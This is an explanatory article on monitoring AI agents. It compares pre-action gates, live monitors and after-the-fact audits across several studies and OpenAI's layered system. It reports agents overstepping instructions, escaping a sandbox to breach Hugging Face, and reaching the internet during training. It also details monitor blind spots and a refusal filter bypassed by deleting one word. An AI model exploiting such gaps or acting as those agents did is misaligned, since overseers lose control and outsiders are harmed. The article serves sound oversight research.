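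Their measure of how early violations are detected has a similar problem. The researchers capped detection time at the end of the loop, so in the second set the average was 8.6 iterations both with the audit and with the single-run defence alone, which never halted a loop. The measure therefore can't distinguish finding every violation the next morning from finding none, though the difference would matter a lot to a company that could still close a compromised account that morning.

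LoopHarness's detection time averaged 1.6 iterations. It did not halt 15.7% of the harmful loops in this set, but none of the attacks succeeded. It can refuse a job or withdraw a tool without stopping the loop, so counting halts would understate how much it prevented.

### What the final response reveals

The reviewer that saw only the final response apparently stopped harmful and innocent work about equally often, as a reviewer that halted loops at random would. Violations fell from 97.6% to 88.4%, while the share of innocent target jobs that the agent completed fell from 97.3% to 87.8%.

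It did better in the second set of loops, halting 32.2% of the harmful ones and none of the innocent ones, so a final response can contain useful evidence, depending on the attack. But these halts still came an average of 4.8 iterations after the first violation.

A supervisor who reads only an agent's final response is relying on the agent's own account of its work. In the desktop tests by Kumar and colleagues, agents' claims to have completed a task became less reliable as runs got longer. The final response is therefore least reliable in long runs, which are also the hardest to check in other ways.

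### Better timing or better records?

LoopHarness differed from the audit in more than timing. It kept records of refusals, approvals and finished jobs for the whole loop, while the setups with the final-response reviewer and the audit lacked the components that keep these records. Most violations in the main test were designed so that only such records would reveal them.

The records seem to have mattered a great deal, since monitoring online didn't help without LoopHarness's admission check. When Wu and colleagues removed the check, LoopHarness still ran online but failed in 97.5% of the loops with a refused job, the same share as with the audit.

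LoopHarness's arbiter also works after the fact, reviewing each job once the agent has finished it. It still prevented every violation of the kind it was meant to catch, so a review after a run can come early enough to prevent violations in the loop.

An after-the-fact auditor with LoopHarness's records could probably have detected most of these violations too. For instance, if the agent repeats a finished job, a list of completed jobs shows the repeat just as clearly afterward. The experiment doesn't include such an auditor, so its 97.6% and 0.1% are not a fair comparison of after-the-fact and online review in general.

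### Reading one step at a time

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, giving the same models the same material in two ways, though it uses written reasoning instead of agents' actions. Three language models wrote numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 107 contained an error, and the researchers marked the first false step in each of those.

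Eight models then monitored the solutions. In one condition, a monitor read a whole solution and gave one verdict. In the other, it read one step at a time with the later steps hidden, and a solution counted as flagged if the monitor flagged any step. The monitors never saw the correct answer.

| | One step at a time | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.614 | 0.637 |
| Flawed solutions missed | 42.2% | 38.3% |
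| Flawed solutions with the first false step named exactly | 19.6% | 26.1% |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of flawed solutions that the monitor flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. The gap between the two conditions is small compared with the differences between monitors. With whole solutions, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.525 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.844 for Claude Fable 5.

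Yeadon and colleagues warn that the two conditions aren't matched. A monitor reading step by step can't see later steps, gets the text in pieces and must give a verdict on each step, so a twelve-step solution gives it twelve chances to raise a false alarm instead of one. They take the result as evidence that online monitoring can be harder than tests on whole records suggest, but not as an estimate of how much harder.

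In this experiment, though, the gap seems to come mostly from missed errors rather than false alarms. The averages imply that monitors wrongly flagged about 35% of sound solutions in both conditions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest monitor, even raised slightly fewer false alarms when it read step by step.

The instructions may have caused some of those misses. Under them, the step-by-step monitor had to judge only the latest step and assume that the earlier ones had already been checked. If step 9 made it obvious that step 4 was wrong, the monitor had no proper way to report it. A real online monitor could raise a late alarm about an earlier step, so this design may underestimate what online monitors can detect.

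### Knowing how it ended

Auditors often know how the work turned out, which can help them. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the monitors the correct answer along with the whole solution, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. But nearly all the extra detections came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the share flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. In the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points, which could be chance.

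A program that compared only the final answers would have scored 0.888 on the same solutions. Much of the monitors' improvement therefore came from checking the final answer. Such a check is useful when a mistake leads to a bad outcome, but not when the agent breaks a rule and the result still looks fine.

To test how strongly the conclusion influenced the monitors, the researchers took 82 solutions with a wrong final answer and told seven monitors that this answer was correct. The share flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when the monitors were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. The best monitors were affected too. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions when given no answer, but only 19% when given the false one.

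In 177 cases, one of these monitors had identified the exact false step without an answer to compare. When given the matching false answer, the monitors passed 98 of those 177 solutions, compared with only 2 when given the true answer.

Conversely, when the researchers paired 50 sound solutions with an incorrect answer, the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new alarms, the monitor marked a step in the middle of the solution as wrong, although the reference labels contained no error there.

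An auditor of agents might make both mistakes. It may dismiss a suspicious step if the morning summary reports that the agent paid every claim and nobody has complained, and it may blame a harmless step after a known incident. The evidence comes from physics solutions, so the effect could be larger or smaller for agents' logs. Tests of auditors should still include a condition in which the outcome is hidden.

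Even when given the correct answer, monitors still often failed to find where a solution first went wrong. They named the exact first false step in 37.9% of flawed solutions, up from 26.1% without the answer. They also pointed to a later step more often, in 34.7% of flawed solutions, up from 20.9%.

The reference labels were hard to produce. Physicists labelled many of the solutions, and two language models debated and labelled all of them. When both sets of labels marked a false step, they marked the same one only 51.4% of the time, and the lead author resolved the disagreements. This matters for testing how early a monitor raises an alarm, because researchers can't measure the delay without deciding where the violation started.

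### Alarms that come before the violation

StepShield, the set of coding runs by Felicia and colleagues, has such a label for every violating run. If the violation starts at step $s_r$ and the first alarm comes at step $s_d$, the alarm counts as early enough when

$$s_r \le s_d \le s_r + 3.$$

The *early intervention rate* is the share of detected violations that meet this condition. The researchers give no credit for an alarm before $s_r$, because they treat it as a false alarm about harmless work.

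The study compared four kinds of detector on 108 violating and 108 harmless runs. The first searched for 847 text patterns, and the second enforced 23 categories of fixed limits, such as a ban on contacting unlisted websites. The third used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge, and the fourth applied the text patterns first and passed uncertain steps to the judge. The last column of the table is the early intervention rate multiplied by the share of violating runs flagged.

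| Detector | Violating runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Timely alarms, share of all violating runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 20% |
| Fixed limits | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | 2% |
| Patterns, then judge | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | 30% |
| Judge alone | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | 85% |

The text patterns flagged most violating runs, but their first alarm came an average of five steps before the violation. Alarms at random steps would have had an early intervention rate of 24%, about the same as the patterns' rate. Felicia and colleagues argue that accuracy can't reveal this difference between detectors. In this test, however, the patterns classified only 54% of runs correctly and the judge 95%, so accuracy was enough to show that the patterns were unreliable.

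The early intervention rate can also mislead because it leaves out missed violations. OpenAI's o4-mini had a rate of 97%, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4 and 89% for GPT-4.1-mini, but it also missed more violations. When missed violations are included, each model raised timely alarms in 85–86% of violating runs.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's risk model warned an average of 3.7 steps before a violation, which they counted as a success. StepShield would give such an early alarm no credit. The risk model suits a company that wants to know when an agent is getting into a risky position, such as holding confidential data with an email tool available, while StepShield's approach suits one that wants to interrupt agents only when they start to break a rule.

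### A timely alarm may still be too late

An alarm that StepShield counts as timely may still come too late to prevent the violation. The monitor examines each action before it runs, so an alarm at $s_r$ could block the violation. But if the agent sends a secret to an outsider at $s_r$ and the alarm comes three steps later, it still counts as timely even though the secret has already leaked. The judge's median alarm came at $s_r$, which is encouraging, but the runs were recordings and nobody tested whether an intervention would have worked.

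Felicia and colleagues also measure the share of text from the violation onwards that an alarm would block. The judge scored 91.2% and the text patterns 78.9%. The patterns look much better here than in the table because this measure ignores premature alarms and missed violations. It also weights steps by length, so a short command that deletes a database counts for less than a long report written afterwards.

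On StepShield's larger set of 1,278 runs, the judge wrongly flagged 36.4% of harmless runs and the text patterns 18.6%, which reverses their earlier ranking. The researchers think this is because they developed the patterns with runs from the same templates. The judge flagged 62% of the violations in this set, with an early intervention rate of 59%, so it raised a timely alarm in only about 37% of the violating runs.

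Three security engineers reviewed 100 violating runs from the larger set and reached an early intervention rate of 92% when they combined their judgements. The judge scored 59% on that set. Felicia and colleagues describe the judge's 89% as close to human performance, but that score comes from the smaller set.

On the larger set, the judge's rate fell from 71% in runs of 3–8 steps to 47% in runs of 15–20 steps. Part of the drop may occur because a four-step window covers most of what remains in a short run. StepShield has no run as long as a 300-step overnight office run. It also doesn't test after-the-fact audits, since all four detectors decided during the run.

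### Naming the step or raising the alarm

*AgentForesight* deals with failed tasks rather than broken rules. It tries to catch the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction could have made the task succeed. After each step, an auditor reads the record so far and either lets the agents continue or raises an alarm that identifies the faulty step and the agent responsible.

A small model with 7 billion parameters was trained on pairs of records that ended just before and just after a decisive error. It identified the right step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised false alarms in 2.4% of successful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model without this training, identified the right step in 54.0% of failed runs and raised false alarms in 43.2% of successful ones. The training seems to have reduced false alarms much more than it improved the auditor's ability to find the error.

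AgentDebug-7B, which read the complete record, scored 9.6 out of 100 for naming the exact step, while the online auditor scored 66.4. This doesn't show that reading the complete record hurts accuracy, because the methods also differed. Both auditors used the same base model, but the online auditor had trained on runs like those in the test, while AgentDebug-7B applied a method for diagnosing runs already known to have failed.

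These scores also don't measure how early the auditor raised the alarm, only how close the step it named was to the true one. If the decisive error is at step 5 and the auditor realises this at step 12, it can name step 5 and get full marks, though the agents may have done seven more steps of damage. The average error of 0.59 steps therefore measures how accurately the auditor located the error, rather than how long it took to detect it.

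The test may also favour the trained auditor, which may partly have learned to recognise inserted errors. The researchers made all of the failed coding runs and most of the failed maths runs by inserting an error into a successful run. The auditor had its largest leads in these two areas, scoring 78.9 against 49.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro in coding and 77.4 against 50.3 in maths. On web research and similar tasks, where most failures arose naturally, it led by 48.7 to 41.8.

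On a separate collection of failed runs, the trained auditor identified the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages can't come from the same number of runs, so they probably cover only the runs in which each model flagged a failure. An auditor that flags only obvious failures would have an advantage on that measure.

### The same auditor before and after the end

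*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on timing because it scored one auditor on both unfinished and finished runs. After each step, a separate language model reads the record so far. The auditor uses that model's internal activity, not its written opinion, to estimate the probability that the run will turn out unsafe. It warns early if the estimate passes a threshold before the run ends, and its last estimate is the verdict on the finished run.

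The table shows how the version based on Llama 3.1 8B performed on ATBench, a collection of agent runs labeled for safety. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Early warning before the end | Verdict on the finished run |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs flagged | 41 of 99 (41.4%) | 91 of 99 (91.9%) |
| Safe runs flagged | 13 of 101 (12.9%) | 21 of 101 (20.8%) |

The auditor detected more than twice as many unsafe runs after they ended as before, with moderately more false alarms. Every other auditor in the comparison also flagged more unsafe ATBench runs after they ended than before. GPT-5.2, for example, flagged 80.0% of unsafe runs after they ended and gave an early warning in 54.5%.

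This nearly isolates the effect of timing, since the model is the same and only the record grows. But the longer record also contains more evidence. If an agent does nothing wrong until its last action, an auditor reading the record before then can only predict the violation. The results don't separate these runs from runs where the violation was already visible and the auditor missed it.

The auditor's training also contributes to the gap. The researchers had only one label per run, so they couldn't mark where the risk began. They trained the auditor to keep its estimates low throughout safe runs, gave little weight to warnings early in unsafe runs, and rewarded estimates that rose towards the end. This keeps the auditor from treating a harmless opening step as unsafe, but it also trains it to warn later.

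When Li and colleagues instead labelled every step of an unsafe run as unsafe, the auditor gave early warnings in 86 of the 99 unsafe runs, but also in 66 of the 101 safe ones. An auditor can therefore easily raise the share of unsafe runs it flags before the end by flagging more runs overall, including safe ones. Qwen3-4B, a small model without special training, called every finished run unsafe, yet had a higher early detection rate (53.7%) than the trained auditor.

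The researchers therefore also measure how well an auditor ranks unfinished unsafe runs above unfinished safe ones, which doesn't depend on the threshold a company chooses. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The trained auditor scored 77.9, the best competitor 62.9, and Qwen3-4B 50.0.

Early detection and ranking scores can move in opposite directions, so early detection alone is a poor basis for choosing an auditor. On ASSE-Safety, another collection of runs, a version of the auditor based on Qwen3-4B gave early warnings in 34.5% of unsafe runs and had a ranking score of 76.9 when it had trained on similar runs. When it had trained only on ATBench, it gave early warnings in 54.2% of unsafe runs, but its ranking score fell to 62.7.

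An early warning in this test means any alarm before the run's last step, even one that comes after the harm. In one ten-step example, the auditor's risk estimate jumped at step 6, before the agent opened a payment session without the user's confirmation. That warning could have prevented the payment, but the researchers selected this single example. They acknowledge that recorded runs can't show whether warnings reduce harm, because nobody can intervene in a recording and see what the agent does next.

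### An experiment that would isolate timing

If the same model receives exactly the same record and instructions, its verdict shouldn't depend on whether it reads them at midnight or the next morning. Timing matters because it determines which evidence exists yet and whether anyone can still act on the verdict. An experiment could separate these two effects by using one model in three roles:

- A *gate* reads the record before each action and can block the action.
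- A *silent monitor* reads the same kind of record at the same points, but nobody sees its verdicts until the loop is over.
- An *auditor* judges each step after the loop, with the later steps available.

All three would need the same records of payments, refusals and approvals, and the same instructions except for when to decide. Comparing completed violations under the gate and the silent monitor would show how much acting in time helps, while comparing the silent monitor's detections with the auditor's would show how much hindsight helps.

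Researchers could run the silent monitor and the auditor on the same loops and compare them loop by loop, because neither interferes with the agent. The gate would need its own loops with a live agent, since each refusal changes what the agent does next. The researchers would also have to run all three on innocent loops, to set thresholds that give each the same rate of false alarms per loop.

The step-by-step monitors would also need permission to raise an alarm about an earlier step, which they didn't have in the physics experiment. The auditor should judge some loops without knowing the outcome, so that the researchers can distinguish between what it learns from later steps and what it infers from a good or bad ending. The researchers would then report detection, delay, completed violations and finished innocent work together.

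The loops from Wu and colleagues would be a good starting point because each harmful loop is already paired with a harmless one. Their 1,000 harmful loops per arrangement would also be enough to detect fairly small differences. A comparison between separate groups needs about 680 harmful loops in each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing detection rates of 85% and 90%.

The result would probably depend on the rule. For a daily spending limit, the silent monitor and the auditor should detect the same violations. If the rule is that every payment needs a confirmation at some point, only the auditor can detect that a confirmation is missing. Results are harder to predict for rules that need judgement, such as a rule against revealing too much about a customer in an email. Later messages might make the auditor's decision easier, or a satisfied customer at the end might lead it to miss a violation.

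## What does each kind of monitoring cost, and how are they combined in use?

A gate adds delay and uses computing power on every action it checks, and it sometimes stops work that broke no rule. An audit doesn't slow the agent down, but the company has to store the records, pay people to review the alerts, and accept any harm the agent did before the audit began. Companies therefore tend to combine the two. They typically run inexpensive checks on nearly everything, have a language model examine a small share of the work, and send only a few cases to people.

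### The price of checking every action

How long a gate takes to run depends mostly on whether it needs a language model. The lineage monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* is an ordinary program, and each check took a median of 24 milliseconds. Used as a gate, it cut the number of attacked runs in which the agent did something forbidden from 52 of 120 to 6 for one agent, and from 58 of 120 to 7 for another. It also reduced the number of innocent runs the agents finished from 214 of 240 to 206.

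A gate that consults a language model can cost far more, because the model may have to read the record again before each action. Suppose each step adds 200 tokens (about 150 words) to the record. An auditor reads a finished run of 300 steps once, which takes 60,000 tokens. A gate that rereads everything so far at each step gets through

$$200 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 300) \approx 9 \text{ million tokens},$$

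or 150 times as much. Reusing the model's earlier processing of the same text lowers the bill. The gate can also read only the most recent steps, but then it may miss the one that matters.

Using the expensive model less often also saves money. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that Anthropic's classifiers for checking its models' output once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and the full analysis only on the small share that looked risky.

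### Letting simple rules choose what the model reads

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, applied the same idea to agents' actions. Simple rules determine whether a model should examine each pending action. Some rules apply to a single action, such as a command that matches a risky pattern. Others apply to a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then attempting to send a message outside the company.

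When a rule fires, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the recent steps and classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run after one "malicious" label or three "suspicious" ones. In live use, it would then block the action and stop the agent.

Another copy of the model wrote the rules and the auditor's instructions, revising them after seeing which runs the system had got wrong. The researchers kept a revision only if it raised the score

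$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} - 0.1 \times \frac{C}{C_0},$$

where $C$ is the number of tokens used per run and $C_0$ is the number used before any tuning. At this setting, eliminating the entire starting cost would be worth as much as catching 10 percentage points more of the unsafe runs.

The table shows results on 149 recorded runs of office tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

| | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Model checks per run | Tokens per run |
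|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rules after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned system used less than a third of the tokens that the full audit used and caught 59 unsafe runs, compared with 66. Ten runs were caught only by the full audit and three only by the tuned system, a difference that could be due to chance. In five of the ten, the rules skipped the action that mattered. Two of these actions were browser clicks recorded only by number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the model read the relevant actions, but its verdicts were too mild or too few to flag the run.

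The full audit's lead came entirely from the rule that three "suspicious" verdicts were enough to flag a run. Without that rule, the full audit would have caught 50 unsafe runs and the tuned system 51. A model that reads more actions has more chances to give suspicious verdicts, so skipping harmless-looking actions saves money but loses the evidence that a slow, cumulative violation leaves.

Zhang and colleagues also counted a run as detected when the model's provider refused to process the audit request. A refusal was the only reason for the alarm in 14 of the 59 runs that the tuned system caught. One of these tasks asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and the request went through once that word was deleted. If refusals didn't count, the tuned system would have caught at least 55.6% of unsafe runs and the full audit at least 64.2%. Blocking an action after a refusal is a cautious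 choice for a gate, but it makes the detection rate depend on a filter that the company doesn't control and the provider may change.

The reduction in token use looks more dependable than the drop in false alarms. On a separate validation set, tuning doubled the share of safe runs flagged, from 4 of 33 to 8 of 33. In two simulated multi-agent systems, the rules cut token use by 82% and 86% while the model still caught all 20 attacks. But the innocent runs there contained almost nothing to set off a rule, so a company whose agents handle confidential files all day would probably see a smaller reduction.

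### Checking old work against a new rule

A gate can apply only the rules that exist when the agent acts. Suppose a company decides in March that agents must never email an address the user didn't mention. The company needs an audit to find which January runs broke the new rule, and it may have to reread thousands of long logs.

The ledgers that Nagarajan and colleagues tested are meant for this situation. Since the model that writes them never sees the rules, one ledger per run can serve every later check. For their longest runs, writing the ledger took about 32,000 tokens and each check about 2,100, while each check of the original log took about 30,100. The cost of checking $k$ rules is therefore roughly

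$$32{,}000 + 2{,}100\,k \quad \text{with a ledger, and} \quad 30{,}100\,k \quad \text{without one.}$$

The ledger uses slightly more tokens for a single rule, but fewer for two or more. With eight rules, it uses about a fifth as many. On shorter customer-service runs it saved less, about half the tokens for seven rules.

Checking ledgers was cheaper than checking full logs, and often more accurate. Across eight sets of rules and 900 runs, a small model did at least as well with ledgers as with full logs on every set, and significantly better on four. For rules that combine several facts, with false alarms limited to 10%, the small model caught 60% of violations when it read ledgers and 6% when it read logs. A model more than twice its size caught 45% when it read logs.

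These savings depend on new rules arriving one at a time. In a test that put ten rules into one request, reading the full log cost about the same as using a ledger and was about as accurate. Providers also usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, so token counts understate the cost of writing the ledger.

Ledgers did worse on runs in which an agent operated a computer. The small model scored 0.770 with ledgers and 0.896 with the logs (guessing would score 0.5), because much of the evidence lay in long file contents and command results. In another set of runs, both the customer and the agent could use tools. The ledgers often didn't record which one had acted, so the model wrongly attributed customers' actions to agents.

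Later checks that use the ledger will miss any fact it leaves out, so Nagarajan and colleagues advise companies to keep the original logs too. Ledgers therefore save computing but not storage. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank could not afford to keep every model call, reasoning step and tool call, and recommend detailed logs only where the stakes are high. That is reasonable for rules the bank already has, but risky for future rules, because the bank can't know in advance which details it will need to check them.

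### Most alerts are about legitimate work

Someone also has to read the alerts. Snowflake, a data storage and analysis company, tested a detector of dangerous activity on records of agents working inside the company. The detector mainly targets people who use agents for unauthorised or offensive cyber activity. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that it flagged.

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions |
|---|---|
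| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Possible detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

Only one in 29 flagged sessions was a confirmed detection. If each review took 15 minutes, reviewers would have spent about 150 hours in total, or about seven hours per confirmed case. Much of the authorised work resembled an attack because it involved security reviews, permission checks or repairs to a computing environment.

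Snowflake warns that these figures don't measure the detector's accuracy in regular use. They also can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, because that requires the number of innocent sessions the detector didn't flag. If there were 100,000 innocent sessions in total, 561 false alarms would be a rate of about 0.6%.

To tell the confirmed cases from the rest, reviewers needed to know who had asked for the work, whether that person was authorised, and what the agent had done. Snowflake now plans to put this information at the top of each case before a person reviews it. A monitor that keeps a record of approvals could probably dismiss some of these alerts by itself.

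### What people notice when they approve an action

Asking a person before the action avoids the wait for an audit, but the person has to understand what they are approving. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* includes an experiment with 80 volunteers, who each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

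- A short description of the action.
- The exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient.
- Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step.
- The same facts as the full log, arranged around one statement of what the action would do, with links to the steps behind it.

In the invoice case, the last display showed the volunteer that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, but not whether this broke the rule.

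| Display | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence at all. Stating the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted rate of forbidden approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, but the 95% interval ranged from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

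For cumulative violations, volunteers approved 22 of 80 forbidden actions when shown the stated consequence and 29 of 80 when shown the log, a difference that could also be due to chance. When the violation depended on several linked steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either display. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several others before it left. But with only 30 decisions per display, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

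Real approvers would probably do worse than these volunteers, who saw a forbidden action in half their cases and had good reason to stay alert. The paper recommends letting the gate decide the cases it can and sending the cases it marks "unknown" to people, with a note on what evidence is missing.

### How developers check their agents

The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* spent much of their effort before and after a run. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces. Afterwards, they read the code and ran tests. They had to repeat this review after every correction, because an agent asked to fix one fault might also change something else.

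Some people found that correcting an agent mid-run didn't work, so they stopped it and started again with a new prompt. A live alarm can therefore be more expensive than it looks, because a company may lose the whole run over a single mistake.

To save time, developers assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. These shortcuts are understandable given how much code agents produce, but they offer little protection against an agent breaking rules. A program can pass its tests even if the agent copied customer data to build it. One developer gave two agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* showed in experiments that leading models often make the same mistakes.

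Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers' agents mostly did small jobs. Reading every line afterwards is much harder when an agent has run all night, so these habits may already have changed.

### What OpenAI checks, and how quickly

OpenAI combines most of these methods and has described its arrangements in unusual detail. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the review step at the boundary of Codex's sandbox with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. The agent carried out 9,280 of them in the sandbox without review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

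Reviewing all 720 requests at 33 seconds each, the time volunteers took when the consequence was stated, would have taken more than six and a half hours. In practice, Trębacz and colleagues found that frequent prompts led some users to turn off the restrictions or to approve every command starting with "python" in advance.

In tests with artificial cases, the reviewing model stopped 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of actions prompted by hostile text. These figures cover only requests that reach the reviewer. The reviewer can't catch a violation that happens entirely inside the sandbox, so OpenAI also monitors what agents do there.

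In March 2026, OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal coding agents reviewed each session only after it had ended, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. By October, a model was reviewing these agents at the end of every turn and whenever they condensed their earlier work to save space, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. OpenAI checks its most advanced models in the same way during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. Because a single turn can be long, the company aims to check at least every 30 minutes.

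OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the system into layers, which become more expensive as the number of cases shrinks:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI skips this layer for internal coding work and for training runs of its most advanced models, which go straight to the next one.
2. A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
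3. If that model is suspicious, an investigating agent reads the longer history and can run code to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's record with network logs and other data before deciding whether to alert a person.

The first-layer classifiers can miss violations, so OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. This helps measure the misses more than prevent them, since the sample would contain only about five of every 100 missed violations.

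Monitoring is used alongside checks of the finished product. OpenAI has a model review every proposed change to its code. The model can read the rest of the code and run it, so it can test the product, unlike a person who reads only the summary, but it doesn't judge how the agent made it.

An incident in July 2026 showed the need for broad coverage. During a security test, OpenAI's agents left their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for that test, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026). The company later replayed the recorded activity through its improved system. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business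 Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

An alert at that point would have been too late to keep the agents in the sandbox but early enough for someone to prevent the more serious breach. But the replay was a favourable test, because OpenAI had strengthened the system after studying this incident. A new case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

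Delays of this length are acceptable only when the harm takes hours to develop. An office agent that made one payment a minute could send 15 before such an alert, so payments need a gate. Acting on an alert can also disrupt work, even when the alert is correct. Diario TI reports that after the September case, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.
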